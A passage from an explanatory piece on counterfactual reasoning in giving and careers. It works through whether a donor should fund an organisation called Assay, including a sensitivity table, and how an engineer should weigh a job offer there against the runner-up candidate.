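Finally, the donor considers who else would pay. A large funder seems to have a 60% chance of covering the $500,000 otherwise. In that case, the gift would free the funder's money for its next-best grant, which does 0.8 units of good per dollar. The gift is therefore worth 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.04 units per dollar, slightly more than the alternative.

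The donor is unsure of every figure, so recalculates the result with a low and a high guess for each, leaving the others unchanged:

| Figure | Range of guesses | Value of the gift per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by the next dollar | 0.5 to 6 units | 0.62 to 2.16 |
| Share of the value that would exist without Assay | 90% to 0% | 0.56 to 1.28 |
| Chance that the large funder would pay | 95% to 5% | 0.83 to 1.37 |
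| Value of the large funder's next-best grant | 0.2 to 1.5 units | 0.68 to 1.46 |

The estimate of the good done by the next dollar affects the verdict most, because the donor is least sure of it. Reading three of Assay's past checks with an expert would help more than refining the other guesses. If Assay were an old organisation and the donor were confident that this estimate lay between 1.5 and 2.5, the result would vary only from 0.90 to 1.18, and the large funder's plans would matter more.

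Even so, the donor should contact the large funder first, because it takes one email. If the funder is certain to pay, the gift is worth 0.8 units per dollar however good Assay is, and the donor should choose the alternative. If the funder has already refused, the gift is worth 1.4, provided the funder didn't refuse because of a problem the donor had missed.

For an engineer with an offer from Assay, the runner-up, whom Assay would otherwise hire, matters most. Suppose the engineer's work there would be worth 100 a year, or 70 after subtracting the 30% that would exist anyway. The engineer's next-best job would add 35, and the runner-up could add 20 elsewhere.

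If Assay has no acceptable second choice, the engineer adds the full 70 and should accept the offer. If the second choice is just as good and certain to accept, the engineer adds only the 20 that the second choice would do elsewhere if not hired, and should take the other job.
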